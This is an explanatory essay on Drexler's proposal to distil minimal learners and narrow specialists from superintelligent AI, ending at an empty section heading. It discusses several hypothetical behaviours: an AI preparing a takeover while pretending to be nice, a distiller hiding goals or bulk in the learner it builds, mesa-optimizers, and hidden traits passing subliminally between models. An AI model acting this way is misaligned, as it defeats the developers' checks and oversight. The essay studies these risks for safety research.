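# Eric Drexler's "MDL Intelligence Distillation": getting bounded problem-solvers from superintelligent AI

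## What the report proposes and the situation it was written for

Eric Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) is a 17-page technical report on how to use superintelligent AI before anyone knows how to make a superintelligent agent safe. Superintelligent AI here means AI that outperforms people at learning or at the work that learning makes possible, and an agent is a system that pursues goals by planning and acting in the world. Drexler, an American engineer best known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, wrote the report at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford that closed in 2024. The report contains arguments and diagrams but no experiments.

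The proposal assumes an AI system that can already build AI systems better than itself. Drexler proposes that its developers ask it for the smallest system that can still learn in an open-ended way, rather than for a more intelligent one, which would be the natural request. He calls this small system an MDL learner, after the statistical principle of minimum description length. Facts about the world take up space, and a learner can acquire them later, so the smallest learner should contain hardly any. The developers then teach copies of the learner one narrow subject each, control what information each copy receives and keeps, and connect the resulting specialists into systems that do useful work, such as engineering design. If all goes well, these systems solve problems at a superhuman level but lack strong agency, which is the combination of broad world knowledge, long-range goals, plans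 of wide scope and the means to carry them out. When FHI announced the report, it acknowledged that how many applications would be safe under this approach was an open question.

### From Minsky to Bostrom

Drexler dates his concern with AI risk to about 1977. Around 1990 he told Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee at MIT, about some strategies for managing untrustworthy AI systems. To illustrate how a modest goal can call for drastic means, Minsky remarked that for an infant, learning a language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that turning the resources of the universe into computers is a potential subgoal of a machine that tries to play perfect chess. Minsky suggested that Drexler write up his ideas, but Drexler put it off. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, three years after the report, he spoke of "decades of procrastination on something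 important".

Drexler finally presented the ideas at FHI on 4 December 2014. FHI researcher Anders Sandberg suggested that he write a brief summary, and the April 2015 report follows the talk. By then the subject had a standard reference, *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, which examined the problems that superintelligent agents would pose and suggested that adequate solutions might take a long time to find. Drexler accepts that diagnosis and asks what to do if the technology arrives before those solutions.

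He pins the situation down with four assumptions:

1. AI technology has reached the threshold of rapid, open-ended recursive improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn.
2. The contents and workings of the emerging superintelligent systems are effectively opaque.
3. Continuing pressure to apply AI ensures that people will use superintelligence widely.
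4. Nobody has a fully adequate solution to the problems of superintelligent agency ready to put in place.

Drexler deliberately chose a hard case, and notes that the same strategies would also work in easier ones. Because he assumes the systems are opaque, for instance, his methods have to work without anyone understanding what goes on inside them. Recursive improvement creates the danger, but the distillation also depends on it, because only an AI that can build AI can do the distilling. He also assumes there will be pressure to use superintelligence, which rules out the simplest answer of leaving it unused. He thinks it unwise to plan on everyone abstaining, given the momentum of competitive research and the potential rewards, including profit, scientific knowledge, material wealth and health. A reader who believes that governments could enforce abstention will find the case for an interim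 measure less urgent.

Drexler claims three benefits for such a measure. It can give researchers more time to study the long-term control of AI, it can let them experiment with working and possibly surprising AI technology, and it may let them apply superintelligent problem-solvers to the problem of managing superintelligence. The opportunity to experiment follows almost directly from having the tools. The extra time is less certain. Specialists give researchers extra time only if they satisfy enough of the demand that nobody builds an unrestricted agent in the meantime, and Drexler's own assumption about competitive pressure makes that less likely. Help with managing superintelligence, which he calls "perhaps" the crucial benefit, depends largely on whether the problem can be divided into narrow technical pieces. A theorem prover that knows no history or politics could prove properties of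 a control scheme, but it could not work out what people would want the scheme to protect. Drexler lists whether superintelligent assistance could help with problems of value among his open questions.

### Two paths from the same starting point

Drexler sets the route to danger beside the one he recommends, stage by stage:

| Path to unsafe agents | Path to low-risk tools |
|---|---|
| Recursive improvement proceeds open-ended and unguided | Recursive improvement proceeds in measured, repeatable steps |
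| A superintelligent system emerges | Superintelligent learners with minimal content emerge |
| It gains broad knowledge of the world | Tutors give systems built from them specialised knowledge |
| It develops explicit, long-range goals | These systems explore solutions to given problems |
| It develops plans for action on a global scale | They compute with the resources assigned to them |
| It finds effective means to carry out its plans | They finish their tasks by delivering answers |

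Both paths begin with AI improving AI. At that stage, the only difference is that developers on the low-risk path save copies of the system's state (checkpoints) and record the steps that led to each interesting result, so that they can go back and try another route. Drexler observes that this is standard research practice. Later, the system on the other path accumulates whatever knowledge it can reach and arrives at its own goals, plans and means. On the low-risk path, people choose the curriculum, the problem and the budget, and the work ends when the system produces an answer.

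The phrase "superintelligent learners with minimal content" is a contradiction under the older definition by the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that knows no chemistry and no Chinese doesn't meet that definition. Drexler replies that the definition conflates learning ability with competence. People call an infant intelligent because it can learn, although it can do almost nothing that an adult can, and they call an expert intelligent because the expert can solve hard problems. Drexler added in 2018 that the expert would still count as intelligent if someone could switch off the learning capacity in the expert's brain. Software routinely separates the two, since a training process produces a program that can then run without learning anything further.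 Drexler therefore uses "superintelligence" for superhuman learning ability and for the superhuman competence that results from it, without implying that any given system has a particular competence. An MDL learner has the learning ability but hardly any competence, while a finished specialist is competent in its subject and may no longer need the ability to learn.

That makes a superintelligence with almost no knowledge conceivable, but whether one can be built small is an empirical question about learning systems.

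Drexler's left-hand column, which lists knowledge, goals, plans and means, closely resembles the takeover scenario in Bostrom's book but leaves out concealment. As the online reading-group post *Superintelligence 8* outlines that scenario, an AI becomes the main force in its own improvement, then prepares covertly, forming a robust long-term plan while pretending to be nice, and only afterwards acts openly. The omission matters because the AI that developers ask to do the distilling might be the one concealing its aims.

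### The assumption about the order of events

Drexler addresses this possibility by explicitly assuming that, on the way to dangerous superintelligence, the capacity for recursive improvement comes before the risk from strong agents. If it does not come first on its own, developers can make it do so by returning to an early, harmless checkpoint and redeveloping the capacity along a different route, under control. In either case, they apply their control measures in what he calls a "non-adversarial context", with an AI that has no goals of its own for the outcome.

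The 2015 report does not settle whether this order is plausible. Building AI systems is technical work that takes knowledge of algorithms and computers, and it does not seem to require a grasp of politics or an ambition to change the world. A system could therefore become very good at it while lacking most of what the left-hand column lists. But extended technical work also takes planning, and Drexler concedes near the end of the report that means-ends analysis forms a continuum from circuit design to strategic planning. If skill at one brings skill at the other, the interval between useful AI development and strong agency may be short or may not exist.

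If the assumption is false, problems can start at the first step. An AI with its own aims could build content that serves them into structures that the learner needs to pass its tests. It could also return a larger system than necessary and present it as the smallest possible. Its developers would have no absolute standard for checking this, since no computer program can find the shortest description in every case. Later safeguards would also be weaker, because carefully controlling what a learner is taught gives little assurance when nobody knows what it contained beforehand.

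Redeveloping from a checkpoint can solve some versions of this problem, but it has requirements. Somebody must have saved a copy early enough and have grounds for calling it harmless. Because the systems are too opaque to inspect, those grounds have to come from how little the copy can do. The new route must then reach recursive improvement without producing an agent. If the old route produced a dangerous agent through some accident of its training data or objectives, a variation may well avoid that result. But if agency is part of what makes a system good at improving AI, every route will produce such an agent, and the rest of the procedure will have nothing safe to start from. Redevelopment also takes time, during which competitors carry on.

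### What "description length" measures

The word "compact" has so far stood in for a quantity with a definition. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, starts from the idea that any regularity in a body of data allows a shorter description of it, so that learning and compression amount to the same thing. In its simplest form the principle selects the hypothesis H that minimises

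L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number needed to state the data D with the hypothesis's help.

Suppose a coin that lands heads 90% of the time comes up heads in exactly 900 of 1,000 tosses. Recording each toss as a zero or a one takes 1,000 bits. An efficient code uses short descriptions for frequent outcomes and long ones for rare outcomes. An outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is about 0.152 bits for a head and 3.32 for a tail. The 900 heads then take 137 bits and the 100 tails take 332, or 469 in all. The recipient must also know the coin's bias. A thousand tosses determine the bias only to within a few percentage points, so it needn't be stated very precisely, and stating it takes about half of log₂ 1,000, or 5 bits. The total is roughly 474 bits, less than half the original.

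If the coin had shown 510 heads, a model with a 51% bias would have saved only about 0.3 bits on the data but taken 5 bits to state. The principle would then keep the fair-coin hypothesis, because a detail belongs in the model only if it saves more bits than it takes to state.

Drexler applies the measure to the length of the AI system itself and replaces the data term with a pass mark on a set of tests. He wants the shortest system that passes. Because the tests follow a period of teaching, a system gains nothing by starting with knowledge that its teachers can supply.

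The length of a system's description depends on the language used. Grünwald cites a theorem that limits the difference. It says that the shortest descriptions of the same data in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by no more than a constant, however long the data. For a very long record the constant hardly matters, but an MDL learner is meant to be small, so the constant may make up most of its length. Drexler lists the choice of language among his open questions. He rejects Turing machines, the minimal computers of mathematical theory, as impractical, and suggests a high-level language that can call on a library of packaged, opaque algorithms, each cited by its index number. This is convenient, but a citation takes only a few bits however much the algorithm contains, so minimizing description length doesn't limit what is in the library, and somebody would have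 to vet it separately. For neural networks, the choice of numerical precision matters too. According to *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), describing a network with a two-part code means rounding its parameters to a chosen precision, which affects the balance between the two terms.

### Two meanings of "distillation"

A month before Drexler's report appeared, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used "distillation" to mean training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *Distilling Model Knowledge*, a thesis from October 2015, described this usage as a recent coinage. It has since become the usual one, so readers may misread Drexler, who uses the word in a different sense.

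In the method of Hinton and colleagues, the large model assigns a probability to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Shown a handwritten 2, it might give one chance in a million that the digit is a 3 and one in a billion that it is a 7, and the ratio reveals something about which digits resemble each other. To make such tiny numbers count, the researchers compute the probabilities as

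qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the model's raw score for answer i, and raise the "temperature" T above its normal value of 1, which evens the probabilities out. The small model then trains to match them. On a standard set of handwritten digits the large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146; when the smaller network also learned from the large one's outputs, it made 74.

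Knowledge distillation aims to preserve a large network's knowledge in a smaller one, whereas Drexler wants to discard the knowledge and preserve the ability to learn. In one distillation experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected a single bias value, the network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's outputs for other digits had conveyed what a 3 looks like. Training an MDL learner to imitate an opaque AI could therefore transfer knowledge that the learner is supposed to lack, even if the examples were carefully filtered. Drexler's procedure instead has the capable AI write a new system, which developers judge by its size and by how well it learns afterwards.

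## Producing a general learner with as little knowledge as possible

Drexler writes the request to the capable AI as an operator, Improve, with three inputs: a base AI that does the work, an object AI for it to rewrite, and a metric that defines what counts as better. He uses it in three ways:

1. Improve(base AI, object AI, metric(tasks, smarter)) → smarter AI
2. Improve(base AI, object AI, metric(tasks, smaller)) → smaller AI
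3. Improve(initial AI, initial AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled AI

The first request is ordinary recursive improvement. The second changes only the metric, so that smaller systems score better as long as they still pass. In the third, the initial AI rewrites a copy of itself, and the resulting system must also be able to improve AI systems. The result is the most compact learner of this kind that the initial AI could build with the resources it had.

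Drexler treats building a compact general learner as one more engineering task for an AI that can make smarter systems. Such an AI could presumably write a compact program that learns chess, or one that learns to win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and he regards the general learner as fundamentally the same sort of product.

### What drops out

Vocabulary is the clearest case because it is bulky and easy to teach. A learner without a vocabulary can't work one out unaided, because it couldn't know whether to produce a dictionary of English, Chinese, Klingon or Chicomuceltec, an extinct Mayan language. Infants show that a general learner can start without one. In Drexler's account, they begin with strong expectations about the abstract structure of language but very weak ones about its words.

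Drexler extends the argument to every body of contingent knowledge: history, most of biology, and even the parts of chemistry that depend on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. The knowledge the learner must keep, perhaps only implicitly, falls roughly within mathematics, logic, statistics, computer science and systems science. Removing that knowledge would add little safety, because a strong learner could rederive much of it.

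Minimizing description length should remove detailed plans for the same reason it should remove vocabulary. A plan for acting on the outside world has to specify places, people, machines and institutions, which are contingent facts that a learner doesn't need in order to learn. However, Drexler claims high confidence only about removing knowledge not directly related to the learning tests, so what the learner retains depends largely on how the tests are written. For example, it will retain English if a test requires fluent English before the learner has been taught any.

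An AI might hide a plan inside a structure that the tests require. Drexler answers that a superintelligent distiller could replace that structure with a new, compact one that does the same job, and that "needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded." Similarly, an accountant can replace a tangled spreadsheet with a new one that gives the right totals without finding out what the old formulas did. But the distiller has to be honest, and the method only removes hidden content that makes the structure noticeably larger.

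### The learning kernel of 2019

Drexler returned to the procedure in 2019, renamed the MDL learner a "learning kernel" and defined more exactly what the distilling systems should minimise. Given computing resources, auxiliary components and a set of demonstration tasks, a learning kernel can expand into a family of systems that perform those tasks at a required level. His suggested tasks include language translation, robotic control, chemical synthesis, theorem proving and strategic planning. A kernel counts as general if it can expand to cover a sufficiently broad range of them. Among kernels that qualify, the best has the lowest value of

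L + λR,

where L is the number of bits in a string that decompresses and compiles to build the kernel, R is the quantity of resources it consumes in expansion, and λ is the exchange rate between the two.

Without the second term, the winner could be an absurd candidate, such as a program that tries every possible program in order of length until one passes the tests. It would be very short but take impossibly long to run. Drexler wants description length to weigh heavily and the resource term only to exclude candidates that need excessive computation. That means a low λ, but he doesn't give a value, and the value can determine which candidate wins.

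In an invented example, learner A has 8 million bits, of which 6 million hold a vocabulary (100,000 entries of 60 bits each), and it needs 100 units of computing to expand. Learner B has only 2 million bits and no vocabulary, but it needs 300 units because it must learn the words.

| Bits charged per unit of computing | Learner A | Learner B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9 million | 5 million | B |
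| 30,000 | 11 million | 11 million | Tie |
| 50,000 | 13 million | 17 million | A |

The choice of rate therefore determines whether distillation removes the vocabulary. Commercial developers would have reason to set the rate high, since they pay for computing every time they expand a copy, while storing a few million bits is practically free. Drexler partly answers this problem by noting that developers can install vocabulary as well as teach it. If loading a dictionary into B took 20 units instead of the 200 it uses to learn words, the tie would move to 300,000 bits per unit and B would win on every line of the table. Skills that take long practice and have no equivalent of a dictionary to load are more likely to remain if the rate is badly chosen.

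### A small learner in practice

Nobody has distilled a general learner in Drexler's sense, but Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built a very small learner that has no pretraining. Their program, CompressARC, attempts the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. CompressARC's network has 76,000 parameters and learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve.

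It does so by looking for a short description of the puzzle. The network turns a block of input numbers z into grids, and training minimises

KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy(network's output, known grids).

The first term approximates the bits needed to specify z, which the program draws from a distribution with learned mean μ and spread Σ. The second approximates the bits needed to correct the network's output until it matches the grids already known. Neither term includes the missing answer, so the program fills that grid with whatever its short description of the other grids implies. After 2,000 training steps, or about 20 minutes per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. A standard image network that also learned only from the puzzle it was solving solved 0.75%. OpenAI's o3, which had learned from internet-scale data, had scored 87.5% on a different set of ARC-AGI-1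 puzzles in 2024.

Compression can be seen in one puzzle, where the solver must colour boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. CompressARC began with 18 places to store information about the puzzle, and during training the information in 14 of them fell to zero. The other four held the positions of the dividing rows and columns and a table matching colours to directions. The program emptied the 14 without being told which ones to empty, and Drexler relies on this behaviour when he says that developers can discard structures they don't understand. In some repeat runs, though, one of the four necessary places also emptied, and the program then usually failed to find the answer.

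The experiment differs from Drexler's procedure in several ways. People engineered the learner heavily, building in the knowledge that colours are interchangeable and that a rotated puzzle is still the same puzzle, and they used the benchmark's training puzzles to refine the design. Liao and Gu also minimise the description of a puzzle, without counting the network's weights, whereas Drexler would minimise the learner. Finally, CompressARC learns only one kind of puzzle. So although the experiment is good evidence that a learner can do something interesting with almost no data, it is weak evidence that a general learner would be small.

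### Goals are shorter than plans

Even if distillation works as intended on facts and plans, it may not remove a goal, because a goal may need very little space. Suppose a goal takes 200 bits, enough for 25 characters of plain text and 0.01% of learner B. At 10,000 bits per unit of computing, removing it would improve B's score as much as saving 0.02 of its 300 units. The distilling AI finds only the smallest system it can, and its attempts could easily differ in size by far more than 200 bits.

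Starting a learner without knowledge does rule out some goals. A goal about elections or share prices requires concepts that the learner lacks, and those concepts take a long description even when the goal itself is short. A goal about the learner's own test score, supply of data or computing power requires almost no such concepts. Drexler's example of an infant is awkward here because a newborn knows no language but already gets thirsty, and in Minsky's remark thirst makes it learn to talk.

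The argument so far shows only that the pressure to remove a goal is weak. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that pressure for short descriptions can also favour systems that pursue an objective. It calls these systems mesa-optimizers, meaning learned systems that search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside them. In its example, a list of every turn through a long maze takes many bits, while a general procedure for finding paths takes few. Selecting for the shortest program may therefore produce one that can solve any maze, even if training contained only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to have the opposite effect, because it favours answers worked out in advance. In Drexler's sum the same λ controls both, so the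 low rate that removes the vocabulary also favours search.

Breadth pushes the same way. In a toy model, Hubinger and colleagues suppose that a training process has P bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It spends f(x) of them on building a system that can do x bits of searching for itself whenever it meets a task, and spreads the rest over N different kinds of task. It then chooses x to maximise

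(P − f(x))/N + x.

Adding one more bit of built-in search is worthwhile whenever it takes fewer than N bits. If it takes 50 bits, search is worth adding once there are more than 50 kinds of task. Drexler's tests have to cover a broad range to produce a general learner. Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting tasks as a remedy, for instance by building many separate AI services. That suits the specialists Drexler trains later, but it can't help at the distillation step.

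Search alone is no cause for alarm. Drexler is asking for a learner, and every learning algorithm searches. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, searches through billions of parameter values but has no goals in the world. The danger depends on what the search is for, and compactness is a poor guide to that. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score in training and might take about the same number of bits to specify, so neither the tests nor the length would favour the intended goal.

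### How far the argument from short programs reaches

The most extreme version of the worry concerns Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones, however long they take to run. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains how such programs could contain agents. A few bits are enough to specify a lawful universe, and even very simple rules can produce rich patterns, as they do in the grid of cells in Conway's Game of Life. A universe that runs for long enough may come to contain beings with preferences, and if they realise that somebody is using their world to make predictions, they have a reason to distort those predictions. Critics reply that the beings couldn't tell which events in their world the program outputs.

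In *Open question* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who finds the worry convincing, attributes it to "too much compute". Drexler's 2019 metric penalizes computation, and with any realistic penalty, a program that had to simulate a universe would score worse than almost any other candidate, so the extreme version of the worry doesn't apply to his metric.

Christiano's own question is about the opposite extreme, the smallest circuit that solves a problem. A circuit of logic gates has no loops, so every step of a computation takes up gates. If the circuit contains an agent that has some other goal and predicts well only as a means to it, the agent uses gates to decide whether to predict well. A smaller circuit could have the decision to predict well built in, and would then have no step at which that decision could change.

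In a comment on the post, Wei Dai offered a counterexample from evolution. Working out from first principles how to maximise one's descendants takes a lot of computation, so a minimal circuit for the job might simply pursue useful subgoals, such as tasty food and allies, and keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed, and said his own argument plausibly covered only agents that do the task as a means to something else. A built-in drive to gather data or computing power would be the kind of subgoal Dai described, because it helps with nearly any test of learning and takes few bits to specify.

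Christiano also notes that if someone has cryptographically scrambled the agent's part of the circuit, no efficient procedure can turn that circuit into a smaller one that still works. Drexler's fresh structures avoid this problem only if the distiller can do the job without using the scrambled version.

### Drexler's replies

Drexler has three replies to worries about untrustworthy distillers. Developers can add distillation steps as they redevelop the system from an early checkpoint. They can also have several different systems compete to produce the smallest kernel. And they can set tasks with limits on time and resources, because he thinks such tasks don't naturally lead a system to seek power or self-preservation as a means to its end.

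Competition is the most useful of these against bulky content because it gives developers a standard of comparison that they otherwise lack. If one system returns 2.5 million bits and another passes the same tests with 2 million, developers can discard the first without knowing what the extra half million contained. The comparison would not reveal a 200-bit goal, since two honest systems might return 2,000,000 and 2,001,500 bits just because one is slightly better at compression.

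Bounded tasks and early checkpoints both make it less likely that the system doing the distilling has aims of its own to pass on. They do less to prevent a drive that arises in the product because it helps to pass the tests, since even an entirely honest distiller following its instructions could select for that drive. To select against it, developers would have to design tests in which the drive would lead to behaviour other than what they intended, and it is hard to know which tests would do this when the systems are opaque.

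### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments on language models have since examined whether pressure for simplicity removes unwanted dispositions. They build on an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, have it continue lists of numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else. They then train a "student" that starts from the same base model on the remaining lists. Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

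Feng and colleagues tested whether regularization, techniques that hold a model to smaller or simpler changes, would suppress the effect. In one comparison, the student trained on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. When training could alter all of the student's weights, it named the cat 3% of the time. The researchers then froze the weights and trained only a rank-1 adapter, a simple correction to each weight matrix specified by multiplying two lists of numbers. This student named the cat 87% of the time. Explicit penalties on the size of the change also strengthened the transfer. Feng and colleagues suggest that the preference is a simple change, so training that favours simple ways to fit the data will tend to produce it.

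In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect peaked at intermediate adapter sizes and disappeared when all the weights could change. They concluded that it was a by-product of the adapter method. But when Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each size, the peak vanished. With 500,000 examples, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. Another of Nief and colleagues' findings is harder to dismiss. One of their students named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when its standing instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when the instructions were left out. An inherited trait may therefore appear only in some contexts, so tests could miss it.

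The effect extends beyond favourite animals. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In another experiment, the teacher replied in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The student was trained only on numbers, yet it replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names.

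This differs from distillation as Drexler describes it. The students begin as complete copies of a large model, and the pressure for simplicity applies only to the changes made to them, whereas Drexler's distiller writes a new system and the metric counts every bit of it. A preference for cats is a small change to a model that already has the concept of a cat. A learner that has never encountered an animal would need that concept first, and the metric would count the bits needed to encode it.

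Subliminal learning also depends on whether teacher and student share an origin. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared small language models that differed in their initial random weights and the order of their training data. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those that did. When both the weights and the order differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points, although the largest gain was 61.1. A newly written learner should have even less in common with the AI that wrote it.

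Teaching weakens the first of these protections. Each subject a learner masters gives it concepts that can express a new goal in only a few bits. If its teachers use lessons that the original AI wrote, those lessons could also carry traits that no one can detect by reading them.

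## Training specialists, limiting what they retain and combining them

A newly distilled MDL learner can do almost nothing, so its developers first expand it with generic lessons that teach it how to learn. They then copy it and teach each copy one subject. Drexler's examples include theorem proving, computer architecture and the design of hypersonic aircraft. Throughout, the developers control and record what each copy receives, a practice Drexler calls knowledge metering. Because the original learner contained hardly any contingent facts, this record shows roughly what information about the world each copy can have.

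The drawback is that somebody has to choose and audit the lessons. The generic lessons need the most care because every specialist inherits them. Drexler asks which safeguards fail independently of one another. Suppose two specialists check each other's designs and each misses a dangerous flaw one time in a hundred. Both will miss it one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but one time in a hundred if every failure comes from the same bad generic lesson. One warning sign would be a specialist that scores above chance on a subject nobody taught it.

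### Leaving a subject out

Language models train on far more text than people can read, so software has to do most of the auditing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether that works. They removed documents containing two or more terms from a list associated with biological threats. These made up 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models scored at chance on questions about the missing material when they couldn't compare the possible answers, and the researchers found no apparent loss of ability in other subjects. The models also resisted relearning the material over 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

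Developers of a specialist will often have to separate neighbouring subjects, which is harder. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from a model while keeping biology. They tried filtering individual tokens as well as whole documents, partly because an early language model, GPT-2, had learned basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. With token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology. A model trained on unfiltered text needed about 1/7,000 of the computing to match it on medical text. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

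These results support Drexler's claim that developers can control knowledge without understanding how a system represents it. However, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but not for tendencies that require no precise knowledge, such as toxicity. The kind of short goal that might survive distillation is closer to a tendency.

They also tested the filtered models on questions that came with the missing information. An AI model wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A specialist needs this ability, since every task brings information that it has to use. But it means that metering has to continue after training. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage here for companies that keep control of their models, because the companies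 could connect a model to a sensitive database only when it is working for trusted users.

### What a specialist could work out for itself

A record of a specialist's lessons shows what developers taught it, but the specialist may infer more from them. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this. The researchers trained copies of GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements giving distances and compass directions between known cities and five cities identified only by number. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the numbered one, and no single statement gave away the answer. Asked to name a numbered city, the models were right 56% of the time on average. They could also often pick out a typical local food. GPT-4 did better, although the researchers judged the ability unreliable, especially for complicated patterns.

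When the researchers instead put up to 200 such statements in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed at this task, so the inference seems to have happened during training. If so, a copy of the model saved after training would contain it.

GPT-3.5 had learned world geography, so it only had to match a position to a known city. A specialist that had never learned any geography might work out the places' relative positions, but it could not name them. Omitting background knowledge therefore limits inference as well as recall. However, a superhuman learner should need far fewer hints than GPT-3.5 did.

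Later work on models with broad knowledge to draw on makes auditing each lesson separately look less adequate. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) concerns models that use facts from earlier training to interpret later examples, so auditors would have to consider the generic and specialist lessons together. Narrow lessons can also have broad effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act as if it were from the nineteenth century in general.

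Drexler accepts that the limits of inference are clear only in some subjects. If the lessons include samples of everyday knowledge about the world, he thinks it may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" how much a system could infer from them.

### Whether narrow teaching is enough

Metering could also fail by leaving specialists incompetent. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this with an artificial task. Given a string of bits, a network must determine whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. Each of four simple skills covers four positions, and a composite skill covers all sixteen. Of 40 networks trained on the simple skills and the composite together, 27 learned the composite within two billion examples, but none of the 40 trained on the composite alone did. A network that has learned the four simple skills only needs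 to combine four answers, whereas the others have to learn the sixteen-position rule all at once.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. In robotics, narrower training has even helped. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) compares one model trained on 100 tasks with a bank of models trained on subsets of them. The shared model succeeded 27.2% of the time and the bank 40.6%, although earlier evaluations had determined which model handled each task.

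Drexler's curriculum could include the simple skills that a composite skill depends on, so the parity result is a problem for his proposal only if developers want to leave out one of those simple skills. A specialist that designs brackets can learn mechanics without learning politics, but one that explains designs to people probably needs some understanding of what people know and want.

### Secondary distillation

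Once a specialist has learned its subject, developers can distil it again, testing it only on its own kind of task. The new version should lose whatever the task doesn't require, which may include the ability to learn. This protects against later inference better than metering does, because a system that can't learn can't build on what it receives. But it may make the specialist worse at problems unlike those in the tests.

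The closest experiment is in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, so it had retained much of its Korean. They also trained a network with random starting weights on the same outputs from the English-only model. It learned Korean at about the same pace as the English-only model.

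That favours Drexler's plan to build fresh structures instead of editing old ones. It also means that a specialist could pass ordinary tests of behaviour while still retaining what it was supposed to lose, so developers should measure how quickly it relearns. Training a new network takes a lot of computing. Lee and colleagues found a method that takes less and starts from a partly randomised copy of the old network. At its strongest setting, it was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computing.

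Developers may prefer to cut parts out of an existing model and retrain it briefly, which Michaud and colleagues found took less data than distilling a small model from scratch. In their artificial task, though, networks cut down to one skill could often recover some of another after a little training. The researchers suggest that if a model's intelligence consists of many separate skills, it should be possible to transfer the relevant ones to a small specialist, but if it comes from a single unified algorithm, narrow systems as strong as general ones may be hard to build. Drexler's separation of learning from competence depends on something like the first possibility, at least for specialists that no longer learn.

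### Fixed formats and fresh starts

Each specialist receives tasks and returns results in a fixed format suited to its subject, such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications. A theorem prover that can output only proofs can't ask its user to do something for it. The format also rules out any good answer that doesn't fit it.

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, redesign a stent, the mesh tube that holds an artery open. The model wrote files setting up to about 1,650 values, and separate software built, simulated and scored each design. Within 15 simulations, the model lowered the chosen measure of strain by 32%, while an industrial optimiser achieved a 10% reduction from the same starting design. The file format didn't allow the widths of the stent's legs to be set independently,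 and allowing this was the first change the model proposed at the end.

Earlier sessions had included requests too, and the researchers had enlarged the format in response. The final run began with no record of those sessions but with the larger format. Such requests are reasonable, and developers who want better designs will tend to grant them, so a narrow format may widen over time.

In Drexler's checkpoint/restart, every task begins from the same saved state, so the specialist can't piece together a picture of the world from many tasks. For example, requests for brackets reveal something about gravity, standard screw sizes and the customer's industry. If each request carried 20 bits of such information, 10,000 requests would carry 200,000, but a system that restarts every time would never hold more than 20. The drawbacks are that the system doesn't learn from experience and that one very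 long task can still reveal a lot. Developers could detect a failure fairly easily by repeating an old request with the same random settings, since a system without leftover memory should give exactly the same answer.

### Designing a bracket

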